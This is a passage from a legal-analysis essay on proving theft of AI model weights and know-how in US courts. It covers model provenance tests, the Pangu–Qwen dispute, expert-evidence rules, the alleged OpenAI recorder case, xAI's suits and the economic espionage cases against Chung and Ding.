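The factor *n*! (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1) allows for every order in which the columns could stand.

One of their experiments shows how quickly the evidence can build up. They took a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, threw away its token table and trained a new one with a different vocabulary. For this model, which has 896 columns, a score below about 102 is no evidence, because the formula doesn't give a figure below one until the score passes that point. The score was 94.5 after 1.64 billion tokens of training, too low to count, but 179.6 after 3.28 billion, which puts the chance of coincidence at about 1 in 10^4750. The new table had to work with the old layers, so training pulled it back towards the shape of the discarded table.

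Zhang and Goldstein's method made no errors on LeaFBench, a public benchmark for tests of this kind. Four rival methods that also need the weights averaged between 81.2 and 99.6 per cent. The gap between them is wider if an examiner tolerates false alarms in only one per cent of unrelated pairs. The best of the four then still finds 99 per cent of the related pairs, while the weakest finds 37 per cent. Outside the benchmark, Zhang and Goldstein also recognised models whose developers had cut out layers or expanded a smaller model into a larger one. They showed that SOLAR-10.7B's developers had joined the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B to its last 24.

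Models can also be merged by averaging their weights, but the evidence on that is thinner. The paper on REEF, one of the four rivals, reported in 2025 that the method still recognised merged models, but on LeaFBench it was right in only 89 per cent of cases.

The method has two limits that could matter at trial. First, it cannot tell which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third. This is a problem if the victim built its model on a published one, because the suspect may have started from the same public file. It is less of a problem for a closed model that its developer trained from scratch, since outsiders had no lawful way to start from its weights. Second, the method treats two models as related if they began from the same random numbers, even if nobody copied anything. Zhang and Goldstein trained small models on different data but with the same seed, the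 setting that determines those numbers, and their test still classed the models as related. A defence expert could suggest that both companies had used the same seed and the same standard software, so the lab should be ready to prove how it started its own training.

A distilled model tests as unrelated to the original because it starts from its own random weights, and Zhu and colleagues' definition of independence covers this case. A positive result therefore counters a company's claim that it only trained on the other model's public answers. The company is not necessarily innocent if the result is negative, because it might have run the stolen model privately and trained a new one on its outputs.

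### Comparing the answers

If the suspect company sells access to its model but keeps the weights private, outsiders can only compare the model's answers with those of other models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same short, random prompts to several models and count how often each pair gives the same first token. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would complete the same way.

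A rate of agreement means little without a comparison, so the tester also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models that have no connection to it. If the suspect agrees with the stolen model on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 450, for example, the tester calculates whether chance could explain a gap that large. The tester repeats the calculation for every control and reports a link only if the suspect is significantly closer to the stolen model than to each of them.

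On more than 600 public models, 90 to 95 per cent of the links that the tester reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real links. With 5 to 10 per cent of reported links false, the tester can help decide which companies deserve a closer look, but its result is nowhere near enough to convict one on its own. The largest of the models had four billion parameters, compared with a trillion in the example above. Nikolić and colleagues also expect the tester to miss links after heavy further training, and to report false ones when two developers have used similar data or the controls are poorly chosen. They did not test it against a company trying to hide the connection.

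Distillation is a worse problem for this approach than for comparing weights, because a distilled model may well answer like a model derived from the original's weights. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that even models of different origin give nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts. A company that admits to distillation could therefore accept the test result and still deny having the weights.

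| What happened to the stolen model | Comparing weights | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Zhu and colleagues found every related pair, including one after 750 billion more tokens | Nikolić and colleagues found 80 to 90 per cent of links, with misses likelier after heavy training |
| Reuse of some layers | Tests can often show which layers match | Changes of design may cause misses |
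| Distillation into a new model | Counts as unrelated | May look related |

Some of a model's answers are much better evidence of copying than others. In 2024, the developers of the Chinese model MiniCPM suspected that another model, Llama3-V, was a copy. Zhang and Goldstein describe a test that used rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, as questions and the modern characters as answers. A model that gets such questions right must have learned the answers somewhere. A lab could keep a set of similar questions, much as mapmakers have long included invented streets to catch copyists. The defence could still say that its model learned the answers by distillation, but only if the lab's model had ever given them to a customer.

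### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

The most public dispute about a model's origin shows that a striking number can fall far short of proof. In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Huawei had presented Pangu as its own work, trained from scratch. Its research laboratory, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation and said it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model.

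The accusation rests on a 2025 paper by Yoon, Chun and colleagues, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. For each layer of a model, they measured how widely the numbers vary in each of four tables in its attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier word influences the next. This gives four curves per model, with one point for each layer. They then calculated how closely two models' curves match, with 1 meaning identical shapes. Pangu and Qwen averaged 0.927, while most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

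The method did recognise several models whose descent was public knowledge, including a Qwen model that Alibaba had expanded from a smaller one, which is what Yoon and colleagues believe Huawei did. But their wider comparison covered only twelve models, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9 without any suggestion of theft. The paper sets no cut-off above which two models count as related. In cross-examination, a lawyer could also challenge it for giving the length of Pangu's training as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another, and for speculating that Huawei's engineers knew about the misconduct.

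Later evidence supports the method more strongly than the paper does. When Zhang and Goldstein compared their own method with four others on LeaFBench, this one did best of the four, with 99.6 per cent accuracy. They nevertheless list Pangu among models "of unclear origin", and their own method could not determine which of two related models came first. The resemblance is too strong to dismiss, and a prosecutor with a similar result would have good reason to investigate. But that result would not be enough to convict anyone without a stronger test or a witness who had seen the work.

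Alibaba had published Qwen's weights under a licence that allows others to build on them, so there was no trade secret to steal, and the complaint was about credit and honesty. Outsiders could also check the claim because both models were public. A lab whose closed model had leaked would have to give an expert access to its weights, and if the suspect kept its own model closed, the expert could compare only the models' answers.

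### Getting a provenance test into court

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal court. Since it was amended in December 2023, it has expressly required the side calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts and come from reliable methods, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested factors for judging whether a method is reliable: whether it can be and has been tested, whether it has been published and peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely specialists accept it.

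Comparing weights should do well on testing and error rates, since an expert can try the method on models with a known history. Standards and acceptance are harder to show, because new methods appear every few months and no single procedure has become the accepted one. For example, *AttnDiff* (2026) draws its fingerprint from the attention mechanism, and *Who Built This Model?* (2026) from the mathematical spectrum of the weights. A judge could still admit a careful test, because *Daubert* does not require every factor to favor admission. An expert who relied only on the suspect model's answers would have more trouble defending the error rate, and might do better to present the result as one piece of evidence among several.

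Neither *Chung* nor *Ding* involved a test of this kind, so a prosecutor would have to prepare for a first hearing on it. A blind trial would help. The lab could give the expert the suspect model without its name, mixed with unrelated models and known descendants of about the same size, and see whether the test sorted them correctly. The expert should run at least two methods that look at different parts of the weights, and tell the court about any that failed.

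A figure of 1 in 10^4750 is only the chance that models with independent random starts would match by coincidence. The chance that somebody mislabelled a file is vastly greater, and so is the chance that the two companies used the same public model or the same seed. Jurors could easily mistake the figure for the probability that the company is innocent, and a judge should not let the expert suggest that. The expert can properly say that the two sets of weights have a common origin. Prosecutors would still need other witnesses and records to prove who took the file and whether the company knew it was stolen.

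## Know-how taken by memory or by listening

Nobody can memorise a trillion weights, but a researcher who has spent months on a training run will know much of the recipe by heart, including the mix of data, the settings that kept the run stable, and the ideas that wasted time. The researcher can repeat it at a new company without copying a file, so investigators would find no upload or drive. A model provenance test would not help either, because a model trained from a stolen recipe starts from its own random weights.

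### General skill and specific secrets

Employees may take their general skill and knowledge to the next job, but not their employer's secrets. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, applied that distinction to the EEA in *United States v. Martin* (2000), a case about a chemist at a veterinary products company who sent its confidential information to a competitor. The court said that section 1832 was meant to stop a company's former employees and their new employers from exploiting its confidential information, not to punish competition, even when a competitor relies on what those employees know.

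The distinction between general knowledge and a lab's secrets is hard to apply. For example, any competent researcher knows that the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training moves the weights, should usually rise at the start of a run and fall later. The exact schedule that kept one lab's largest model stable, after several other schedules had failed, is much more likely to qualify as a secret. Most of what a researcher knows falls between these two, and people who have worked at three labs may not remember where they learned a particular trick.

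Memorised information can still be a trade secret. In *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), an unrelated civil case, Ohio's Supreme Court ruled against a pension analyst who had left his firm without any documents and relied on memory to approach 15 of its clients. The court saw no reason to treat a memorised client list differently from a written one. The ruling does not bind a federal court applying the EEA, but the Act's definition of a trade secret supports the same conclusion because it covers information "whether or how stored".

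Choosing which act to charge is a bigger problem for prosecutors. Chung was guilty because he possessed papers that he knew he had no right to keep. A researcher who learned a setting on the job obtained it lawfully and cannot return the memory when leaving, so resigning with it is hard to describe as theft. Both sections of the EEA also forbid communicating a secret without authorization, so the stronger charge is for telling somebody the setting, which would most likely happen at the researcher's new company.

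The results of failed experiments can qualify as trade secrets too. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act says that lengthy and expensive research proving that a process will not work could be very valuable to a competitor. A rival could use a list of abandoned ideas, as it could use Boeing's task-and-hours lists, to decide where not to spend money.

But this kind of claim is hard on employees, who can hardly repeat a known mistake to protect a former employer. During the 2018 trial of Waymo's suit against Uber over self-driving technology, Judge William Alsup asked whether an engineer was supposed to get a frontal lobotomy before the next job. The companies settled within days, so he never had to answer the question. Prosecutors could reasonably charge a researcher who took a written log of failures, but they would have a very poor case against one who merely said "I wouldn't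 bother with that."

### California's ban on non-compete agreements

In much of the United States, an employer can reduce this risk by having staff agree not to join a competitor for a year. California has long refused to enforce such agreements. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court declined to exempt even narrow restrictions.

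Employers have tried other ways to keep former employees out of competing jobs. Some courts outside California accept the theory of "inevitable disclosure", which lets a judge bar an employee from a job they could not do without using the old employer's secrets. California's Court of Appeal rejected that theory in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), it struck down a trading firm's confidentiality terms because they were so broad that they effectively barred a former employee from the industry. The federal law that lets trade secret owners sue also forbids injunctions that prevent someone from taking a job. Any conditions a court places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

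California's AI labs can still require confidentiality, restrict who sees the training recipe and pay people to stay, but they cannot treat a move to a competitor as wrongful in itself. This also affects criminal cases, because a prosecutor cannot ask a jury to infer theft from the fact that an employee resigned and took a better-paid job doing the same work.

### What a jury would need

A civil plaintiff can often describe its secret more precisely as the case goes on. In *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that the federal civil law does not require an owner to identify its secrets precisely before the parties start exchanging evidence. A criminal defendant needs to know much earlier what the alleged secret is. "Our approach to training" is too vague, so prosecutors would have to name particular values or results, show that each was secret on the relevant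 date, and prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant passed it on.

When someone copies a file, the copy supplies most of that proof. If they carry the know-how in memory, the evidence has to come from its later disclosure or use, such as a message, notes of a meeting, a colleague willing to testify, or the new employer's code. If the old lab had settled on an unusual value for some setting, such as 0.000273, and the same number appeared in the competitor's code a week after the researcher arrived, coincidence would be hard to believe. A match on a round number such as 0.0003 would prove almost nothing.

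The defendant's state of mind is also harder to prove. In Chung's case, Carney could rely on Boeing's rules and the agreements Chung had signed. Similar agreements would help prosecute a researcher, but a remembered number isn't marked proprietary, and many researchers would honestly regard it as part of their expertise.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Someone can also take spoken know-how from meetings they were not allowed to hear. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in that room frequently covered proprietary research, product plans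 and the company's technical progress. Alfozan had no authority to attend them.

He faces one count under the federal Wiretap Act of using or "endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. There has been no verdict or plea, so the account below describes allegations.

*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives the fullest description of the FBI's affidavit. About six weeks before the recorder was installed, Alfozan allegedly asked an internal OpenAI assistant which rooms hosted important meetings and where outside partners usually met. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to design a continuous audio recorder with an encrypted memory card, and to plan a second and third unit. The complaint does not charge her. The room had no camera when the recorder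 was installed, on about 28 September, but other cameras in the building showed Alfozan nearby on ten days that month. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October. Security staff found a second recording board in a bag he had left in a printer room that day.

OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files from the card, and Gioino reports that nobody knows whether the device captured a conversation. Some press accounts have nonetheless presented the recording as fact, including the headline of Moon (2026), *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. OpenAI said that no model weights, source code or customer data were taken, according to Constantin (2026), *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*.

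### The alleged Saudi link

When the case became public, prosecutors did not allege that any foreign government had directed Alfozan, though the Justice Department's counterintelligence section was assisting. In a memo filed on 18 October in the dispute over bail, they said he was in "frequent communication" with a member of the Saudi royal family who had repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture in the kingdom. He had allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Prosecutors also said that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for the flight on which Alfozan's wife and son left the country the day after his arrest.

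His lawyers said he planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and had bought the family's one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview the next month.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held on 19 October, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay any bond in full, which Tse compared to a blank cheque. EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026) reports that by 24 October investigators were considering an economic espionage charge over a possible plan to share information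 with Saudi officials, but had not filed one.

A month later prosecutors added that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, Moon reports. Tse nevertheless changed his mind on 24 November and granted release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan had to put up half himself, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He also had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The newspaper's summary, that prosecutors had presented no proof of ties to the Saudi government, seems too strong. Prosecutors had described several contacts with Saudi officials, though they had not charged him with spying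 for any of them.

The next day, the government asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that those contacts gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that a hearing on the request was due on 3 December.

### Why charge a wiretap

Prosecutors have not explained why they chose this charge, but the evidence suggests some reasons. The Wiretap Act does not require them to show that anyone in the room discussed a trade secret, or to identify a beneficiary. The Act also covers an "endeavor" to intercept, so an unreadable memory card does not defeat the charge. The cameras, the chatbot prompts and the device are directly relevant to what the government must prove.

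Time probably mattered as well, because Alfozan had a flight booked for 12 October, and prosecutors told the court on 8 October that he would have an incentive to flee if he learned of the case. They could conceivably have charged him with attempt under the EEA, but they would have had to say what information he was after and whom he meant to benefit. If the Dropbox files and photographs turn out to contain secrets, they could make an EEA charge easier, because prosecutors can show them to a jury, which they can't do with a lost conversation.

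The Wiretap Act would not help prosecute most people who take know-how by listening. Federal law generally allows a participant to record a conversation, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong, while California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. A researcher who was invited to a meeting and remembered what was said, without recording it, has not intercepted anything under either law.

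### xAI's suits

Elon Musk's company xAI brought the first major civil cases between AI developers over departing staff. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer who intended to join OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files before he left. The following month, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor. To get such an order, the owner of a trade secret has to show only that it is likely to win, and xAI could point to alleged copying as well as to what Li knew.

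By February 2026, the FBI was also investigating Li, and the civil suit against him was still open. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v. OpenAI lawsuit*, the lawyer Sarah Tishler explains that if Li refused to answer questions in the civil suit, xAI could ask the court to hold his silence against him, but if he answered, he might help the criminal case against him. She says the FBI was trying to prove that he took a trade secret for OpenAI's benefit, knowing that this would harm xAI.

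xAI's suit against OpenAI, filed in September 2025, went much worse. It accused OpenAI of poaching staff and encouraging them to bring secrets, including source code. Lin dismissed it on 24 February 2026. The complaint pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) quotes her on the two things that were missing: facts indicating that OpenAI had induced the employees to steal, or that they had used stolen secrets once they worked there.

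Lin let xAI try again but refused to give it six months to investigate first, reasoning that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). A prosecutor has one advantage over a company here, because a grand jury can demand a competitor's messages before anyone has been charged.

The revised complaint focused on Li, and on 15 June Lin dismissed it too, this time without leave to amend. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to divulge anything about xAI's chatbot Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Lin held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over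 Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The order ended the case in her court but did not decide xAI's separate claims against Li.

xAI lost at a stage where it had only to allege facts that made its claim plausible. Prosecutors going after a company that hired someone for their knowledge would have to prove far more.

### Three researchers

Suppose that three researchers worked on the same training run and then joined the same competitor.

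The first researcher uploads the settings file to a personal account on the last day. The uploaded file shows exactly what was taken and when, and a log probably ties the upload to one person. Prosecutors could charge the copying under section 1832 even if the competitor never saw the file, provided they could prove the required intent. The defence would have to argue that the settings were already known, or that the researcher kept them for an innocent reason.

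The second remembers ten settings, without copying anything, and types them into the competitor's code. The settings could be just as valuable. If each had five plausible values, there would be almost ten million combinations (5^10). No competitor would try them all, but even changing one setting at a time would take 40 test runs beyond the first, which would cost $2 million at a hypothetical $50,000 each. So the law could well treat the ten settings as a trade secret. The crime would be hard to prove, though, because the lab has no record of the loss and might never learn of it. Prosecutors would probably have no case without the competitor's code or a witness.

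At the third researcher's new job, a manager asks how to stop a large run from becoming unstable. If the researcher answers, "Lower the learning rate and check the data for duplicates," that is general skill, and Lin's June ruling, though in a civil case, suggests that the manager did nothing wrong by asking. If the manager instead asks for the exact values the old lab used, and the researcher supplies them knowing that they are secret, the researcher is in the same position as the second researcher. The manager could also be guilty of receiving the secret or of conspiracy, but prosecutors would need evidence of the conversation.

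## Proving intent to benefit a foreign government

A researcher who takes secrets to an ordinary competitor has committed theft of trade secrets at most. To convict a researcher of economic espionage, prosecutors must also prove that the researcher intended or knew, at the time of the charged act, that a foreign state would benefit. Chung's prosecutors could meet this requirement more easily because he kept Boeing's papers for years, and they could look for his intent at any point within the limitations period. Ding's prosecutors told the jury about a theft that ended in April 2023, but their evidence about the Chinese state came from the following autumn.

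### Chung's letters

In 1979 Chung sent course materials and magazine articles to a professor at the Harbin Institute of Technology. He wrote that he wished to contribute "to China's Four Modernizations", the government's plan to modernise agriculture, industry, defence and science. In July 1985 a state aircraft factory in Nanchang gave him a list of questions about the fatigue life of aircraft and helicopters, and he later sent its chief engineer the answers he could not give during his visit. When another official asked him about aircraft that year, Chung also offered information on the Space Shuttle, which he wrote was "classified as secret".

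The limitations period began on 6 February 2003, so prosecutors could use these letters only as evidence of Chung's intent. Graber reasoned that a judge could infer from the letters and Chung's later conduct that he still intended to benefit China. Chung had set out to do so in the 1980s, when he answered officials' requests and lectured to Chinese engineers. He gave another talk on the shuttle in 2001, catalogued Boeing specifications in 2003, and still had thousands of the company's documents in 2006.

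Chung's lawyers replied that a general wish to share technical papers did not prove what he intended to do with the six trade secrets. Graber thought a judge could infer his intent from his history of passing on similar papers. Only Chung's own testimony supported the alternative, that he wanted the documents for his book. Graber's reasoning is fair, but it depends heavily on the 2001 talk. Without that talk, her account would contain no proven help to China between the 1980s and the search of his house.

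A conspiracy requires a continuing agreement between at least two people, so one person's intent is not enough, even if it lasts 20 years. Graber found no proof of a lasting agreement between Chung and Gu Weihao. Gu had told Chung in April 1988 that there was "no need to limit the scope" of what he sent, but the only later correspondence prosecutors had was purely personal. Journal entries about occasional dinners with Chinese consuls did not persuade her either.

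She accepted that Chung had conspired with Chi Mak. Gu had twice named Mak as the route for sending information, and Mak's name was on one of Chung's specifications. Chung's journals record a social visit with Mak in 2002, but she describes no contact between the two men after February 2003, only Chung's own downloading, indexing and storing. In an AI case, old messages could help show what an engineer intended, as long as the engineer still had the file. A prosecutor adding a conspiracy charge would be unwise to count on a court drawing another inference this generous.

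### Buyers, grants and customers

In later cases, the result has often depended on what the foreign state was going to get.

| Defendant | Evidence about the Chinese state | Result on economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Lan Lee and Yuefei Ge, chip engineers | Plans to seek money for their start-up from the 863 Program, a state technology fund | No conviction: in 2009 a jury acquitted them on some counts and deadlocked on the others |
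| Hanjuan Jin, Motorola engineer | Work for a Chinese company that supplied the army | Acquitted by a judge in 2012, but convicted of theft |
| Walter Liew, engineer and businessman | Contracts with state-owned companies | Convicted by a jury in 2014 |
| Shan Shi, Texas businessman | The government's wish to obtain the technology | Acquitted by a jury in 2019, but convicted of conspiracy to steal |
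| Yanjun Xu, intelligence officer | His own job | Convicted by a jury in 2021 |
| Xiaoqing Zheng, General Electric engineer | Local government support for his companies, and work with state institutions | Convicted of conspiracy by a jury in 2022, upheld in 2024 |
| Fujian Jinhua, chipmaker | The company's state ownership | Acquitted by a judge in 2024 |
| Ji Wang, scientist at the glassmaker Corning | Negotiations with government bodies for investment | Convicted by a jury in November 2025 |

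Liew sold DuPont's process to Chinese state-owned companies. His contracts with the Pangang Group were worth about $28 million, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, and prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials had made the technology a priority in the early 1990s. His conviction was the first by a jury for economic espionage, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017). Xu's jury had to infer even less, because he was a deputy division director in a provincial branch of China's Ministry of State Security, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*.

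A state-owned defendant does not guarantee a conviction. Prosecutors accused Fujian Jinhua of obtaining memory-chip secrets that belonged to the American company Micron. Fujian Jinhua's state ownership made a benefit to the state fairly easy to show, but Judge Maxine Chesney, who heard the case without a jury, was not persuaded that the company had misappropriated the secrets. The government's earlier actions against the company did not help prosecutors prove the theft either. The government had stopped American firms from selling it components and software, and President Trump had cited the company in a speech to the United Nations, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*.

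In Jin's case, by contrast, the theft was easier to prove than the intent. Customs officers stopped her at a Chicago airport in 2007 with a one-way ticket to Beijing and more than 1,000 Motorola documents, and Judge Ruben Castillo readily found that she had stolen trade secrets. She had also done work for a Chinese company with military customers, but he was not convinced that she intended or knew that taking these particular documents would benefit the Chinese government. A defendant who works for a state supplier may steal from an American company for unrelated reasons.

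Government demand for a technology is also weak evidence of intent on its own. After a jury acquitted Shi of conspiring to commit economic espionage, an official said that he and his partners had wanted "to cash in on the Chinese government's desire" for syntactic foam, a light and buoyant material, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Convicted of Conspiracy to Commit Theft of Trade Secrets*. Lee and Ge's plan to apply for state money was weak evidence for a similar reason, since a grant application mainly shows what the applicant hopes to receive.

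State money can still be part of a strong case. In *United States v. Zheng* (2024), the defendant had taken General Electric's turbine technology and argued on appeal that section 1831 required a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the crime. The Second Circuit disagreed, because the section requires only that the defendant intended or knew that the government would benefit. Local governments had backed Zheng's Chinese companies, which were working with state institutions to develop turbines, so the jury had evidence of what the state would get for its support.

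Wang's case is the most useful comparison with Ding's because the timing links Wang's copying to his dealings with the Chinese government. In July 2016, he copied files on optical fibres for high-powered lasers, which Corning had developed with the Pentagon's research agency. He was already negotiating with Chinese government bodies over a fibre business whose military uses he promoted, and he had recently applied for an award under a national talent programme.

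Prosecutors can avoid having to prove intent to benefit a foreign government by charging only section 1832. On 24 November 2026, a Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of conspiring to steal trade secrets (Robinson, 2026, *Brooklyn jury convicts Huawei of trade-secret conspiracy and Iran sanctions crimes*). The indictment had no economic espionage count, so the jury did not have to decide whether the thefts would benefit the Chinese state.

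### What prosecutors had on Ding

In June 2025, Chhabria refused to dismiss Ding's espionage counts. The defence had argued that the charge required a government to sponsor or coordinate the theft. He answered that section 1831 has "espionage" in its title, but its text requires no such involvement. He also thought "benefit" could include a reputational, strategic or tactical advantage, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025).

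Prosecutors said that Ding knew about China's AI initiatives and wanted to advance the country's goals for its domestic industry. Judge Chhabria called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the People's Republic of China rather than himself. He warned that prosecutors would have to prove a benefit to the state, not "solely China as a country". He let the indictment stand because, according to an internal memo, Ding's company was marketing its services to public universities and city governments.

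Someone who intends to help a country does not necessarily intend to help its government. A successful AI start-up in Shanghai would help China's economy, and the government would probably be pleased. If that were enough to prove economic espionage, almost anybody who stole a secret to start a business abroad would be guilty of it, whether the business was in Shanghai or Toronto. Even one of the prosecutors, Casey Boome, told the jury that it "is not a crime to want to help China succeed", The Wire China reports.

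Most of the state links in that account date from after the charged uploads:

| Date | Event | Link to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Ding starts uploading files | None shown |
| June 2022 | Rongshu offers him a job | None shown; a start-up with private investors |
| April 2023 | He and Rongshu's chairman pitch to three investment firms | None shown |
| 17 April 2023 | The charged period ends | |
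| Early November 2023 | Lingang Group discusses investing 10 million yuan and providing computing power | A state-owned company |
| The next day | He meets officials at a high-tech zone in Chongqing | A government-sponsored zone |
| Late November 2023 | He presents his company to investors in Beijing | Slides name state bodies as customers or prospects |
| Early December 2023 | He applies to a talent programme in Shanghai | A district government oversees it |
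| December 2023 | He downloads the files to his own laptop | |
| 6 January 2024 | FBI agents search his house | |

The slides in Beijing described replicating and upgrading Google's computing platform, then adapting it to "domestic conditions". They listed a public university and an industrial park in Chongqing as customers that were signing contracts or already cooperating. Prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer company, and a think tank belonging to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to the US Department of Justice, the evidence showed that Ding intended to help two government-controlled entities build an AI supercomputer and develop custom AI chips.

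In the talent application, Ding wrote that his product would bring China's computing infrastructure up to "the international level". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* explains that such programmes offer salaries, research funds and laboratory space in return for knowledge from abroad. The application is better evidence of intent to benefit a government than a patriotic remark to a friend, because he was offering a government something in exchange for its support. But the quoted statement is about the country's computing power, and he wrote it more than seven months after the last charged upload.

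### The gap between April and September

At a hearing on 12 May 2026, Chhabria said he was "somewhat skeptical that these espionage counts can hold up" (Swift, 2026, *Former Google engineer's economic espionage conviction questioned by US judge*). At a second hearing, he told prosecutors that they had proved thefts between May 2022 and April 2023 and had evidence that in September and October 2023 Ding wanted to work with state bodies, but that they had "never linked" the two, Courthouse News reported.

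Boome replied that a reasonable jury could find Ding had conceived his plan as early as May 2022 and carried it out later. That is possible, since people do steal things for customers they have yet to approach. But the messages from 2022 and early 2023 are about a private start-up and private investors. In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman, Yuan Ye, asked Ding to tell colleagues about Google's internal document library. Ding also appears to have parted from Yuan in late April 2023, after the charged uploads, so the business he took to state bodies that autumn had different backing.

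Chung had told Chinese officials what he wanted to do for them years before the limitations period, so a judge could infer from those statements what he intended to do with papers he still held. Boome was asking the jury to infer an earlier state of mind from a later sales trip. But people's plans change, especially when investors turn them down, and prosecutors had no letter from 2022 like the one Chung wrote in 1979.

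On 20 August 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He called the case "the rare criminal trial where the government managed to obtain a conviction" without enough evidence on one element (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*). He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone who was. By the last months of 2023, the evidence "merely suggested" an intent "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, 2026, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*).

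Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* summarises the ruling as a failure to prove that Ding "intentionally colluded with the Chinese government". That wording is misleading, because section 1831 does not require collusion, as Chhabria himself had held in 2025. The summary also quotes him describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, by the defence lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), concludes from the case that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. It probably can, since a person without a settled plan is unlikely to have chosen a government to benefit.

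Prosecutors can appeal an acquittal that follows a guilty verdict, because a successful appeal would restore the verdict without a second trial. But in October, Rubenfeld mentioned only Ding's own appeal. That month the State Department imposed sanctions, which don't require a jury's agreement, on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

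### Would a possession charge have worked?

Ding still had the documents in his personal account when he met Lingang Group, applied to the talent programme and flew home to California. If prosecutors had charged him with possessing them during those months, his dealings with state bodies would have taken place during the charged offence. Chung's convictions rested on possession, and Graber asked only whether Chung had the papers and the intent at the same time within the limitations period.

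Prosecutors could have relied on the possession wording, because the Department of Justice indictment cites all three relevant parts of section 1831, including the one on possessing a secret that the defendant knows is stolen. But they would have needed to extend the charged period to the end of 2023 and tell the jury that keeping the files was itself a crime. Instead, they argued after the trial that the uploads and the December download were "different means of committing the same crime". Chhabria told them that they had never presented a December theft to the jury.

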